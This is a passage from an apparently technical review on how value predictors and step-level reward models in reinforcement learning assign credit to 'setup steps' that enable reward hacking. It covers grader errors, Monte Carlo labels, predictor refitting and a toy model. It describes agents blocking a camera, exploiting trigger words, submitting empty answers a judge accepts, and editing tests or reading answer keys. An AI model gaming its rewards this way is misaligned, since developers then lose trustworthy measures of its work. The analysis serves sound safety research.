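Later work suggests that size helps, but that a large critic can still predict badly. *T1* used a critic with the same architecture and size as the agent. On pathfinding runs with a 27-billion-parameter model, the critic's explained variance was −39 when its learning rate was ten times the agent's, far worse than always guessing the average. Doubling the ratio to twenty raised it to 0.11. *T1* also trained the critic for a full pass over the tasks before the agent's first update.

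In *Asymmetric Proximal Policy Optimization*, a single small critic paired with a larger agent did worse than a critic the same size as the agent. *HiPER* (2026), however, found that performance remained competitive with a moderately smaller critic. It tested different critics with the same agent on ALFWorld, a set of household tasks in a text-based environment, using three seeds for each pair. Both studies measured how well the agent performed, so they show only indirectly what the critic could distinguish.

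Nikulkov (2026), in *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions*, measured it more directly, but on chatbot answers, not agents. He trained reward models so that their score at every word predicts the finished answer's score. He then gave them the first half of each of two answers and checked how often they gave the higher score to the answer that people or a model had preferred.

| Size of reward model (Qwen3) | Accuracy on half an answer | Accuracy on the full answer |
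|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 63.5% | 84.2% |
| 1.7B | 57.6% | 86.5% |
| 4B | 78.1% | 89.7% |
| 8B | 74.3% | 90.4% |
| 14B | 88.7% | 93.6% |
| 32B | 88.9% | 93.6% |

Guessing would give 50% accuracy. The models' accuracy differs much more on unfinished answers than on finished ones, and predicting the value of a setup step means judging an unfinished rollout. Accuracy doesn't improve steadily with size, since the 1.7B and 8B models each did worse than the next smaller model.

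Nikulkov also tested whether the scores were true conditional expectations. If they were, the remaining error would be uncorrelated with the current score, but the correlation was positive, so high scores tended to be too low and low scores too high. If a predictor of agent returns had the same tendency, its prediction for a setup step with a high true value would be somewhat too low.

How a predictor represents value affects what it learns, as do its architecture and data. Sun and colleagues trained predictors on the same kind of sampled success rates but represented the value either as a single number or as a probability distribution over possible success rates. Performance varied greatly, although every version has the same best solution. The better choices gained about one to two points.

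#### How much training relies on the critic

These errors affect the agent to the extent that training relies on the critic's predictions. When a PPO critic serves only as a baseline, which the trainer subtracts from the actual return, its errors add noise but don't change the average credit a step gets. With bootstrapping, the credit for a step comes largely from the change in the critic's prediction, as with a foresight reward.

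Wei and colleagues varied this reliance over more than 1,200 training runs, 96 of them with language models, and compared PPO with GRPO, which uses no critic. On maths problems, the best version of PPO led by 1.9 to 2.7 points when each update used 4 or 16 rollouts. With 1,024 rollouts or more, GRPO beat the version of PPO that relied most on its critic and matched or beat the others. On command-line tasks, PPO led by up to 5.9 points at smaller batches, and the methods tied at 2,048 rollouts, though with one training seed each.

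Larger batches average out noise but don't remove a critic's systematic errors. Developers therefore have the best reason to rely on a critic when each rollout takes a lot of compute and they can run only a few, as on long agent tasks. With so few rollouts, a predictor also has the least data for telling a setup step from similar steps. The critics in these experiments had the help of pretraining and hidden information, and Wei and colleagues did not test how critic size affects the comparison.

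### Correct steps and promising steps

An accurate predictor can also fail to flag a setup step, because it estimates the chance of success, not whether the step is correct. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes a process reward model, which judges whether the current step is correct, from a value model, which estimates the chance of reaching the right answer from there. According to *SCAN* (2025), the two can differ partly because the model that finishes the solution makes mistakes, so a correct step can still lead to a wrong answer.

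Zhang, Zheng and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter models on labels from different sources and tested them on ProcessBench, where a model must find the first wrong step in a solution or report that there is none. Models are scored by F1, which is high only if they both find the errors and recognize correct solutions. For outcome labels, they had a model complete each partial solution eight times and labeled its last step correct if any attempt succeeded.

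| Source of labels | Examples | Average F1 | F1 on easy problems (GSM8K) | F1 on hardest problems (Omni-MATH) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcomes of sampled completions | 860,000 | 40.1 | 74.0 | 19.8 |
| Judgments by a language model | 860,000 | 46.5 | 60.9 | 36.1 |
| Human annotators | 264,000 | 56.5 | 68.2 | 44.3 |

Outcome labels gave the best result on easy problems and the worst on the hardest. The model with outcome labels was worse than the one with human labels at finding a wrong step, but better at predicting which solution would be marked correct. It did slightly better at picking the best of eight complete answers, at 65.9% against 64.9%.

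Flawed solutions with correct final answers show the difference most clearly, and they are the closest thing in this work to a hacked rollout. In a manual check, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues found that such solutions become more common as problems get harder. They then tested whether models could find the wrong step. A model trained on an earlier outcome-labeled dataset, Math-Shepherd, found it in 3.8% of cases on average, compared with 38.2% for the model trained on human labels. The outcome-trained model found only about 19% of errors across the whole benchmark, but it did much worse when the final answer was right.

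If steps are scored by predicted success, a wrong step that usually leads to a right answer deserves a high score, and so does a setup step that usually leads to a rewarded exploit. A better predictor of returns would score the setup step closer to its full value, including the reward from the exploit.

Zhang, Zheng and colleagues improved their model by keeping only the roughly 40% of examples on which the outcome labels and a language model's judgment agreed about where the error was. The labels therefore depend on a direct judgment of the steps as well as on outcomes. In Nikulkov's comparison, the 72-billion-parameter model they built this way reached an average F1 of 78.3, against 44.9 for an 8-billion-parameter model trained only on outcomes. Because the models also differ in size, the labels may not explain the whole gap.

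### A weak predictor in Camera Dropbox

A developer might hope that a weak predictor is safe because it can't pick out the setup step. Heath's runs with learned approval seem at first to support this. The agent in his best run never hacked, while the ordinary agent hacked in 91.5% of episodes.

His two logistic classifiers, one for intended behaviour and one for hacking, each turned a weighted sum of its inputs into a probability. He fitted them to 512 or 2,048 examples from sampled rollouts. Each example was a time step, a board position and an action.

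Heath tried this with and without calibration, which adjusts the probabilities to match observed frequencies. He also ran versions with exact approval, with added noise and with deliberate misspecification. The best run used calibration, 512 examples, a one-step horizon and 1,536 training steps.

The agent in that run did the task as intended in 11.9% of episodes, and its average true return was −0.363. An agent would get about the same return if it delivered one box in 12% of episodes and wandered until the time limit in the rest.

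Short training alone could explain the lack of hacking, since 1,536 steps amount to only about 30 full episodes. Heath says longer training might have led to better performance or hacking. He also reports that results can vary between runs even with the same random seed, and most of his configurations used only one seed.

He also raises the possibility that the classifiers were too weak to teach the agent anything. In that case, the absence of hacking would be little evidence that the approval was safe.

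Even with long training and many seeds, the result would not carry over to a predictor fitted to returns. Heath had separate labels for hacked behaviour and subtracted its probability from the approval, whereas a hack raises the observed return, so blurring has opposite effects. Confusing a blocked camera with a harmless position shrinks the penalty for blocking with a classifier like Heath's, but shrinks the reward for blocking with a predictor fitted to returns.

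A predictor fitted to returns would not discourage either step if it had no information about the camera, and it would probably be too weak to teach the agent to deliver a box. Both the task and the hack depend on where the boxes are, so a predictor good enough to guide a box to the hole could probably also detect a box in front of the camera. It would then score that position at about 1.67.

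## Errors in the outcome labels

A predictor that can recognize a setup step still has to learn the step's value from labels, which contain errors. Each label is a 0 or 1 from a single rollout, so it is a noisy estimate of the expected return. The grader also makes mistakes. Hacking credit shrinks if these mistakes are equally common on all rollouts, and it can disappear if they occur mostly on exploits.

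To the developer, any reward for an exploit is a mistake. But the arithmetic below counts a label as an error only if it differs from the running example, in which the grader passes every exploit.

### Sampling noise

The running example needed about 150 rollouts through each step to separate the setup step's 0.615, at a follow-through rate of 30%, from the ordinary step's 0.50. Each rollout returns 0 or 1, so with $n$ rollouts through each step, the estimated difference has a standard error of

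$$\sqrt{\frac{0.615\times0.385+0.50\times0.50}{n}}\approx\frac{0.70}{\sqrt n}$$

At $n=150$, this is half the true difference of 0.115.

With fewer rollouts, the estimate often has the wrong sign. The setup step looks worse than the ordinary step about 30% of the time with 10 rollouts through each, 12% with 50 and 2% with 150. The opposite mistake is also common. At a follow-through rate of 2%, the setup step is worse by 0.039, but it looks better about 35% of the time with 50 rollouts through each.

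These errors average to zero, so they don't change the credit the predictor converges to as rollouts accumulate, unless the network memorizes individual returns.

A developer can also reduce the noise by sampling several completions from the same point and averaging their returns. Eight completions cut the standard deviation of the setup step's label from 0.49 to 0.17, but the average applies only to that one history. If the setup step's true value varies from task to task with a standard deviation of 0.3, then 152 completions, 8 from each of 19 histories, estimate the step's average value about as precisely as 40 separate rollouts. This loss of precision disappears if the developer samples completions after both steps from the same starting point, because the differences between tasks cancel.

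Sampling completions takes a lot of compute. In *Beyond the First Error* (2025), researchers sampled eight completions for each of almost a million steps in maths solutions, which took about 23,040 hours on A100 GPUs. At the same rate, 150 completions per step would take about 430,000 hours.

### Random grading errors

Now suppose the grader reverses each reward with probability $e$, whatever the rollout contains. If the true average return after a step is $m$, the average label is

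$$(1-e)\,m+e\,(1-m)=e+(1-2e)\,m$$

The first $e$ is the same for every step, so it cancels in any comparison. Every difference between two steps shrinks by the factor $1-2e$.

| Share of rewards reversed | Value of setup step | Advantage over ordinary step | Rollouts needed through each step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.615 | 0.115 | 150 |
| 10% | 0.592 | 0.092 | 230 |
| 25% | 0.558 | 0.058 | 600 |
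| 40% | 0.523 | 0.023 | 3,800 |
| 50% | 0.500 | 0 | no number is enough |

Random errors shrink the value the setup step loses in honest attempts and the value it gains from exploits by the same factor, so the break-even rate stays at 1/11. The advantage changes sign only if the grader reverses more than half of all rewards. Random errors don't protect against hacking, because they weaken the signal for honest progress just as much.

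Label errors slow the learning. Under the idealized update used earlier, raising the setup step from 5% of choices to 34% takes 25 updates at an advantage of 0.092, compared with 20 at 0.115. Errors can also lower the step's final share of choices, because many trainers subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model, usually measured by the KL divergence, and training settles where the reward balances the penalty. With a penalty weight of 0.05, the setup step would settle at 34% of choices under a perfect grader and at 25% under one that reverses 10% of rewards.

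Real graders rarely err equally in both directions. If a grader passes a share $a$ of failures and fails a share $b$ of successes, the factor becomes $1-a-b$. In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) derive the same quantity, known as Youden's index, for GRPO. Training favors correct answers if the index is positive, has no effect on average if it is zero, and lets wrong answers take over if it is negative. When they trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on Python tasks with artificial grading errors, accuracy rose or fell as predicted.

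Graders with the same index can lead to different scores. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies of imperfect graders, gives scores from that work at an index of 0.3. The model scored 16.0 when the grader's errors were mostly failing correct programs and 14.6 when they were mostly passing wrong ones, compared with 20.8 with a clean grader.

Training can work despite a lot of random error in the labels. In another study in the review, Qwen2.5-7B rose from 4.82% to 72.02% on a set of maths problems even though the grader reversed the rewards on 40% of the training questions. It reached 75.85% without the reversals. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% were reversed, when the index implies it should only have learned more slowly. These runs rewarded final answers, not individual steps.

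Gupta and Joshi also report measured error rates on 500 maths problems. A rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of correct answers and passed no wrong ones. A language model judge rejected 16.2% of correct answers and passed 33.6% of wrong ones. If these errors were random, the setup step's advantage of 0.115 would fall to 0.103 with the rule-based checker and to 0.058 with the judge.

#### Errors that repeat

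Many grading errors are systematic. A weak test suite for a programming task, for example, passes the same wrong program every time. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) examines such persistent errors in the tests that developers use, and contrasts them with the independent random errors in most robustness studies.

Grading more completions doesn't remove an error that the checker repeats across them. According to Gupta and Joshi, one study found a correlation of 0.53 between checker failures on eight rollouts of the same problem, though shared difficulty may explain part of it. At that correlation, averaging eight gradings reduces the error about as much as averaging 1.7 independent ones.

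A weak test suite doesn't necessarily add hacking credit, however. If it passes wrong programs that honest work produces anyway, it raises the value of both the ordinary step and the setup step. Suppose it passes 20% of failed honest attempts in the running example. The ordinary step is then worth 0.60, honest completions after the setup step are worth 0.56, and the break-even rate is still 1/11. In one training experiment in the review, weak tests for a set of short Python problems raised the training reward by 8.37 points and accuracy on held-out tests by only 0.20. But the share of wrong programs that passed did not grow over 800 training steps, so the model had apparently not learned to aim for such programs.

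### Errors that depend on the exploit

The arithmetic changes if the grader treats exploits differently from honest successes. Suppose it fails a share $d$ of exploits and grades everything else correctly. The average return from exploiting falls from 1 to $1-d$, and the break-even rate becomes

$$q^*=\frac{0.05}{0.55-d}$$

| Share of exploits that fail | Break-even rate | Net advantage at a 30% follow-through rate |
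|---|---|---|
| 0% | 9% | +0.115 |
| 10% | 11% | +0.085 |
| 30% | 20% | +0.025 |
| 40% | 33% | −0.005 |
| 50% | 100% | −0.035 |

Above 50%, training never favors the setup step, even if the agent exploits every time. The hacking credit reaches zero at 55%, where an exploit earns no more reward than honest work after the same setup. By contrast, a grader that failed 30% of all successful rollouts, honest or not, would leave the break-even rate at 9% and the advantage at 0.081.

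The threshold, $1-V_0$, depends on the task because $V_0$ is the value of the ordinary step. If ordinary work succeeds only 10% of the time, the grader has to catch 90% of exploits. A developer can lower this threshold by giving a detected exploit a reward of −1 instead of 0. An exploit is then worth $1-2d$ on average, and catching 25% of them is enough in the running example.

A grader can also wrongly fail honest work, which makes hacking more attractive. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) describes how rigid checkers reject correct maths answers written in an unexpected form. An agent that copies the reference answer also copies its form, so its exploit would pass. If the checker in the running example fails 14% of honest successes but no exploits, the break-even rate falls from 9% to 7%. If it fails 65% of them, the rate falls to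 2%. Gupta and Joshi report both error rates for rule-based checkers, 14% on maths and 65% on general science questions.

One remedy in the 2025 work is to have a small language model recheck answers the rule rejects. This should restore some of the reward for honest work, but it could also reward exploits that the rule rejected if the model wrongly accepts them.

#### Exploits that pay only some of the time

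The closest experimental test is in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026). Researchers trained models on arithmetic problems with a grader that also rewarded wrong answers containing a trigger, such as the word "python" or the opening "Certainly". Gupta and Joshi report that the "python" trigger cut the share of correct answers from 85.6% to 0.6%, while with "Certainly" the share stalled at 64.3%.

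The researchers then made the "python" trigger earn reward only some of the time. When it earned reward 80% of the time, the models learned much more slowly than with a clean grader, but they no longer collapsed completely. The Qwen run headed for collapse at first and began to recover after about step 100. When the trigger earned reward 50% of the time, the models stopped exploiting it and trained almost as well as with a clean grader.

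A break-even rule would predict this, since an exploit that is rewarded half the time is a poor choice for a model that can learn to answer most problems correctly. The Qwen run might have recovered because its honest accuracy came close to the exploit's 80%, but the published account reports no test of this explanation. These experiments graded whole answers, so they show how exploit-dependent errors affect a payoff but not how a predictor passes that effect back to a setup step.

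Language-model judges are a more realistic case. In one set of runs that Gupta and Joshi review, training against a judge collapsed for 5 of 10 random seeds on maths problems, mostly because the agent learned to submit empty answers that the judge accepted. Retraining the judge on the strings it had wrongly accepted prevented the collapses. When the researchers searched for new strings, the retrained judges still passed 8.75% to 31% of them. Those pass rates are more than low enough to remove the setup step's advantage in the running example, but on a task where ordinary work succeeds 10% of the time, an exploit that passes 31% of the time would still be rewarded more often.

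An average failure rate can hide an exploit that always works. Suppose the grader catches every copied solution but never an edited test file, and the agent uses both equally often. Half of all exploits fail, but the steps that lead only to edited tests still get full hacking credit.

### Averaged and any-success labels

A developer who samples $K$ completions from a step can label the step with their average result, or label it 1 if any of them succeeds, as in the recipe described earlier. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (Xie, Xu and colleagues, 2026) calls these methods soft and hard estimation. If each completion succeeds with probability $p$, the soft label averages $p$ for any $K$, while the hard label averages $1-(1-p)^K$.

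On a task that honest completions always fail, $p$ after a setup step is the follow-through rate. If that rate is 5%, the average label is 0.05 under the first rule. Under the second rule, it is about 0.34 with eight completions and 0.56 with sixteen. The ordinary step gets 0 under either rule, so marking a step as good after any success makes the hacking credit about seven times as large with eight completions and eleven times as large with sixteen.

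On easier tasks, the any-success rule shrinks the gap between steps, as the running example showed with four completions. With eight completions, the setup step's advantage at a 30% follow-through rate falls from 0.115 to 0.003. The rule therefore gives hacking credit mostly on hard tasks, where agents already tend to hack more often.

This can reverse the sign of the credit if the predictor doesn't account for task difficulty. In the earlier example with easy and hard tasks, such a predictor gave the setup step a value 0.100 lower than the ordinary step's. With eight completions and the any-success rule, the setup step's value would be 0.14 higher, because the rule raises the labels of hard tasks enough that they no longer pull it below the ordinary step's.

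Random grading errors also do more damage under this rule than under averaging. If the grader reverses 10% of rewards, a step whose completions all fail has a 57% chance of at least one false pass in eight. A setup step with a 5% follow-through rate gets a value of 0.70, so its advantage over the failing step falls from 0.34 to 0.13. Under averaging, the advantage would fall only from 0.05 to 0.04.

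### What Monte Carlo step labels measure

Most of the evidence on noisy step labels comes from process reward models for maths, where researchers count a label as an error if it disagrees with a human annotator.

Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Training Data Efficiency in Multimodal Process Reward Models*, studied a dataset of about 565,000 solutions to problems with images, containing 3.17 million steps. Each step is labeled correct if at least one of its 16 sampled completions succeeds. On average, 85.7% of completions succeeded, and only 3.57% of steps got a negative label. Li and colleagues argue that positive labels based on very few successes behave like reversed labels, because those successes are often incidental, such as when the model later corrects its own mistake. A setup step whose exploit works in only one of the 16 completions would get this kind of positive label.

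They model the problem by reversing a share $\eta$ of labels at random. For a step whose true probability of being correct is $u$, the expected squared size of the training gradient is then proportional to

$$(1-4\eta)\,u(1-u)+\eta$$

Errors shrink the part of the label that depends on the step and add a constant amount of noise. One study trained models on different quarters of its data to find out which solutions are most useful for training. The best model came from a quarter that favored solutions with both positive and negative steps, which had 11.02% negative labels and a success rate of 71.6%. The quarter with the lowest success rates had more negative labels (12.57%) but an average success rate of only 60.1%. Both quarters did better than a random quarter, which had the highest success rate (85.9%) but only 3.61% negative labels. Training on 10% of the data, selected by a score that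 combines mixture and reliability, matched training on the full dataset.

A filter like this would probably remove setup steps that rarely lead to a successful exploit. It would keep those that usually do, since their labels look reliable.

#### Comparisons with human labels

Xie and colleagues checked any-success labels against human ones on PRM800K, a set of maths solutions that people annotated step by step. They used seven Qwen models to complete solutions. The labels agreed with the annotators on 61% to 67% of steps, and their F1 scores ranged from 0.52 to 0.70. The largest model, with 32 billion parameters, got an F1 of 0.55, while a 1.5-billion-parameter model specialized in maths got 0.70. They conclude that neither a stronger completion model nor more samples closes the gap with the human labels.

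The errors go in both directions, because a completer can also recover from a wrong step, which then gets a good label. *SCAN* tested how these errors depend on the completer's ability. It had four models label the 3,400 solutions in ProcessBench, using eight completions per step, and estimated how often each model solved each problem from scratch, using 16 attempts. On problems that a model rarely solved, it tended to place the first error too early, because it could not finish even from a correct partial solution. On problems that the stronger Qwen model usually solved, it often placed the error too late, because it recovered from the mistake.

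*SCAN* concludes that a model trained on such labels estimates only the completer's potential to reach the right answer. A value predictor should learn exactly that potential, so for a value predictor this isn't an error.

Averaging over completions doesn't make this chance a measure of correctness either. Lee and colleagues trained a model on 80,000 maths solutions, with labels averaged over eight completions. The model's scores for correct and incorrect steps overlapped heavily. It ranked a correct step above an incorrect one 75.9% of the time, and its F1 on ProcessBench was 27.7, compared with 36.8 for their best alternative.

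#### Corrections and their effect on hacking credit

Methods that make step labels more accurate can either reduce or increase hacking credit, depending on what they correct.

*SCAN* divides a step's success rate by the completer's success rate on the whole problem, capping the result at 1, so that a weak completer doesn't make correct steps look bad. Suppose honest work always fails, the agent takes the setup step in 40% of rollouts, and it exploits the setup in 5% of those. The completer succeeds in 2% of attempts overall and 5% of attempts that continue from the setup step, so the step's corrected label is 1. In practice, *SCAN* labels only problems that the completer usually solves, which avoids cases this extreme.

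Lee and colleagues' method replaces most of the completions with a measure of how much a step raises the model's probability of the known right answer relative to wrong ones. This cuts labeling time by 84%. Because the measure doesn't need completions that exploit the grader, it would leave out many reward-hack payoffs. But a step that opens a file containing the reference answer would still score highly, because it would sharply raise the probability of that answer.

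Xie and colleagues have a language model read each successful completion and check whether it succeeded by revising the step being labeled. If so, they count the completion as a failure for that step. With a 7-billion-parameter judge, this raised the F1 of one set of labels from 0.52 to 0.69. The F1 of the process reward model trained on the corrected labels rose from 30.4 to 44.3 on ProcessBench. A second stage raised it to 57.4 by replacing labels that differed strongly from the model's predictions. If exploits are frequent, this second stage could strengthen hacking credit, because a model that has learned to predict success after a setup step would overwrite labels that mark setup steps as bad when their completions happened to fail.

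A developer could adapt the first stage to agents by having the judge look for exploits instead of self-correction. The exploits it caught would then count as exploit-dependent failures, and the setup step's remaining credit would depend on the share $d$ that it caught and on the labeling rule. On a task that honest completions always fail, with a follow-through rate of 30%, a judge that caught half of the exploits would cut the averaged label from 0.30 to 0.15. Under the any-success rule with eight completions, the label would only fall from 0.94 to 0.73, because a single missed exploit would mark the setup step as good.

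## Refitting the predictor while the agent learns

The follow-through rate has been fixed so far, but it depends on how the completion policy behaves. When the agent finishes its own rollouts, training changes that behaviour. A predictor fitted only once, before training, still reflects the old rate, while refitting it during training updates the rate. As a result, training can start to encourage a setup step that it used to discourage.

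### Why exploitation rises on its own

Rewarding each step separately removes the agent's reason to prepare an exploit for its own later benefit, but the exploit is still rewarded immediately at the payoff step, so even an agent that optimizes only one step learns to prefer it. In the running example, exploiting gets a reward of 1, while turning to honest work gets a foresight reward of 0.45. If the developer instead rewards the change in predicted value, both rewards fall by the same amount, so the gap is still 0.55.

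The agent can learn to follow through only on rollouts that reach the payoff step, so the follow-through rate rises faster the more often the agent takes the setup step. The agent may also get better at the exploit itself, as the loan-application agent did when it learned to read its own hints.

### A toy model

The model below is invented for illustration, and no experiment produced its numbers. It uses the payoffs of the running example. Let $s$ be the setup rate, the share of rollouts that contain the setup step, and $q$ the follow-through rate. In each round, the developer fits the predictor to the newest rollouts and then trains the agent on its scores:

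$$\frac{s'}{1-s'}=\frac{s}{1-s}\,e^{10\,(0.55q-0.05)}\qquad\qquad\frac{q'}{1-q'}=\frac{q}{1-q}\,e^{5.5\,s}$$

In the first formula, the bracket is the setup step's net advantage, and the factor of 10 covers ten of the idealized updates used earlier. In the second formula, 5.5 is ten times 0.55, the gain from exploiting over honest work. It is multiplied by the setup rate because the agent learns about the payoff step only from rollouts that include a setup step.

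Suppose the agent starts with a setup rate of 10% and a follow-through rate of 2%. The last column shows the setup rate if the developer never refits the predictor.

| Refits so far | Setup rate | Follow-through rate | Net advantage | Share of all rollouts that hack | Setup rate, frozen predictor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0% | 2.0% | −0.039 | 0.2% | 10.0% |
| 1 | 7.0% | 3.4% | −0.031 | 0.2% | 7.0% |
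| 3 | 4.2% | 6.5% | −0.014 | 0.3% | 3.3% |
| 5 | 3.5% | 9.6% | +0.003 | 0.3% | 1.6% |
| 8 | 5.1% | 16.4% | +0.040 | 0.8% | 0.5% |
| 10 | 13.1% | 28.0% | +0.104 | 3.7% | 0.2% |
| 12 | 74.9% | 80.5% | +0.393 | 60.3% | 0.1% |

At first, training discourages the setup step, and the agent takes it less often. But the agent keeps learning to exploit from the rollouts that still contain the step. At the fifth refit, the follow-through rate passes the break-even rate of 9.1%, and from then on each refit gives the setup step a larger advantage. A developer who watched only the overall share of hacks would see less than 1% through the eighth refit and 60% at the twelfth.

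If the agent starts with a setup rate of 2% instead, it abandons the setup step before learning much about the payoff, and its follow-through rate never reaches 3%. The tipping point is a starting setup rate of about 6%.

With a frozen predictor, the setup step dies out even when it starts in 10% of rollouts, although the agent still learns to exploit. The agent's follow-through rate rises to almost 11%, which is above break-even, but the predictor keeps scoring the step as if the rate were 2%. If the developer refitted the predictor after 13 rounds, the setup step would get a small positive advantage of 0.009. But by then only one rollout in 1,400 would contain the step, so the predictor would have almost no examples to learn from.

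Freezing the predictor helps only if the follow-through rate was low when the developer fitted it. A predictor frozen when the rate was 30% would encourage the setup step in every round.

Keeping old rollouts in the data also slows the feedback. If each refit uses all the rollouts so far, in equal numbers per round, a setup step that starts at a rate of 10% dies out, because the early rollouts keep the pooled follow-through rate below break-even. The early rollouts dominate the average because the agent takes the setup step less often each round. In the earlier example of pooled checkpoints, the late rollouts dominated because the late agent took the setup step in most of them.

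#### What the toy leaves out

This model assumes an exact predictor, which would take far more data than a real run provides. At the fifth refit, a batch of 256 rollouts would contain about nine setup steps and, on average, fewer than one exploit, so whether a real predictor favoured the setup step would be mostly luck.

The agent's honest skill never changes in the model, but in a real run it should improve, which makes exploits less attractive. If honest success rose by ten points after both steps, the break-even rate would go from 9% to 11%, and the agent would gain less from exploiting at the payoff step. The model also has no penalty for moving away from the starting model and no grader that catches exploits, either of which could stop the growth.

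Other omitted effects would favour the hack. In the model, the agent learns to exploit only from rollouts with this setup step, but Countdown-Code found that hacking learned on one task can spread to others. An agent could then reach a rarely visited setup state with a high follow-through rate that it learned elsewhere. The 2% starting rate also matters a lot, because at exactly zero the odds stay at zero and the agent never learns the exploit.

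### Unlearning a hack under fixed approval

Farquhar and colleagues ran the reverse case in Camera Dropbox, where they trained an agent out of an established hack. MONA could reduce hacking by steering the agent's exploration away from hacks or by not reinforcing the hacks it does try, and they wanted to separate these two effects. An agent that hacks in every episode has already discovered the hack, so if it stops, the incentives must be responsible.

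The approval in this experiment was fixed, so the hacking agent's rollouts never affected it. In terms of the toy model, the agent's follow-through rate was 100%, but the approval was set as if it were zero. With the toy's payoffs, this mismatch would penalize the setup step by 0.05 in every update, and the step's share of choices would fall from 99% to 1% in about 19 rounds.

The environment still gave a reward of 1 for every box, including the second, which was the payoff. The agent probably stopped hacking because it was no longer rewarded for blocking the camera.

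If the predictor had been refitted to this agent's rollouts, its training data would have contained only hacks. By the earlier estimate, blocking the camera would then have been worth 1.75, compared with 0.90 for the intended delivery, and training would have kept the hack in place. The experimenters did not test refitting with this agent.

So the unlearning result is good evidence that approval unaffected by the agent's exploits can remove an established hack, but it is not evidence about a predictor that learns from them.

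### Why developers refit anyway

Much of the work on step rewards for language models treats a static reward model as the main danger. Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards*, write that optimizing against one eventually leads to over-optimization or reward hacking. As the agent changes, it produces answers unlike those the reward model was trained on, and it can drift towards answers that the reward model overrates.

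Several training runs show the symptom:

- In *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, a step-reward model trained by ordinary supervised fine-tuning caused a 7-billion-parameter maths model to collapse in fewer than 50 iterations. A 1.5-billion-parameter model collapsed after several hundred. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) also cites an earlier argument that hacking is inevitable when step scores are the only reward, and a proposal to mix in verified outcome rewards on part of the data.
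- In *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts* (2026), a judge scored the individual turns of video-editing agents. After update 30, the process reward went on rising while the outcome reward fell. The agents kept calling tools to gather evidence and often stopped before committing to a final result. Reducing the weight of the process reward to zero between updates 20 and 30 mitigated the problem.

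Fading out the step reward works if the outcome reward is sound. If the outcome reward is flawed, fading returns the agent to ordinary reinforcement learning on that reward, which gives full credit to the steps that set up a hack.

The other remedy is to keep updating the reward model. Cui and colleagues do this at every training iteration, and their method, PRIME, needs no step labels. Its reward for each token (a word or part of a word) is

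$$r_\phi(y_t)=\beta\,\log\frac{\pi_\phi(y_t\mid y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t\mid y_{<t})}$$

Here $y_t$ is the token, $y_{<t}$ the text before it, $\pi_\phi$ the reward model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ a fixed reference model and $\beta$ a constant. Training adjusts $\pi_\phi$ so that the sum of these rewards over an answer predicts whether the answer is correct. In each iteration the agent writes four answers to each of 256 problems, a program grades them, and training uses the grades to update both the reward model and the agent.

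After 240 steps, a 7-billion-parameter model trained this way averaged 41.0% on seven maths and coding benchmarks, against 36.9% with outcome rewards alone. Cui and colleagues also compared three reward models. The best one started as a copy of the agent and was updated as the agent trained. A reward model trained beforehand on extra rollouts did worse, whether they froze it or kept updating it.

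#### Two different errors

Refitting the predictor on fresh rollouts corrects over-optimization, where the predicted reward is higher than the realized return, because the new rollouts reveal the gap. It doesn't correct hacking credit, because the prediction for the setup step already matches the realized return, and the return itself is wrong. Refitting keeps the prediction matched to that wrong return as the agent learns. Cui and colleagues' claim that online updating fundamentally mitigates reward hacking therefore holds for over-optimization but not for hacking credit.

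Whether PRIME's updates are safe therefore depends on its grader. For maths, Cui and colleagues reward an exact match with the known answer and, following other work, treat such rewards as unhackable. That is reasonable for a boxed answer, although a model with file access might find the answer key. For code, the reward is the share of test cases the program passes. If the tests are weak or the agent can change them, exploits would enter every update of the reward model.

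In *Unleashing Implicit Rewards*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026) train the model closest to the toy model's value predictor. It learns from outcome labels to score every unfinished answer by its chance of ending correctly. They note that this target depends on the policy that writes the rest of the answer, so it may change for the same beginning as the agent learns. They therefore refresh the model with recent rollouts. If the agent has meanwhile learned to exploit a flaw, the refreshed target reflects the exploit too.

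They also reweight the data, because an agent solves easy problems nearly every time and hard ones almost never. On a problem with an average success rate of $\mu$, a correct answer gets a weight of $1-\mu$ and a wrong one a weight of $\mu$. If the agent solves a problem in 5% of attempts, each success counts 19 times as much as each failure. Within one problem, this doesn't change which of two steps scores higher, but it gives rare successes more influence on the model. On a problem that honest work almost never solves, those successes may well be exploits.

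The order of updating and scoring also matters. In each iteration, the method in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) first updates its step-reward model, then scores the remaining data with the updated model. This keeps the scores aligned with the current agent, but a new exploit can also affect the scores of its setup steps in the same iteration rather than one round later.

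A developer can also refit the step rewards without using outcomes. *Process Reward Models for LLM Agents* (2025) describes a version that learns only from expert demonstrations. In each iteration, it updates the reward to distinguish the demonstrations from the behaviour of all the agent's past versions. If the demonstrations contain no exploit, an agent that starts to exploit should become easier to tell apart from the experts, and the next refit should lower its reward. However, the developer would need demonstrations of the whole task, and an agent trained to match them has less room to improve on them.

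### Checking each experience before learning from it

*Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski, 2026) describes MCVL, a method that lets the predictor keep learning but checks what goes into its data. MCVL works with agents that learn from a stored buffer of transitions, each of which records a state, the action taken there, the reward and the next state.

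When a new transition arrives, MCVL makes two copies of the agent. Both train for the same fixed number of updates, one on the existing buffer and the other on the buffer plus the new transition. MCVL then runs each copy for a set number of steps and scores it with the current reward model and value function, which stay frozen during the comparison. The score is the discounted sum of predicted rewards over those steps, plus the discounted value that the value function predicts from the last step onward. If the copy trained with the new transition scores at least as high as the other, MCVL adds the transition to the buffer. Otherwise it discards the transition and resets the environment. To save compute, MCVL runs this check only when the observed reward differs noticeably from the reward model's prediction.

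#### The tasks and results

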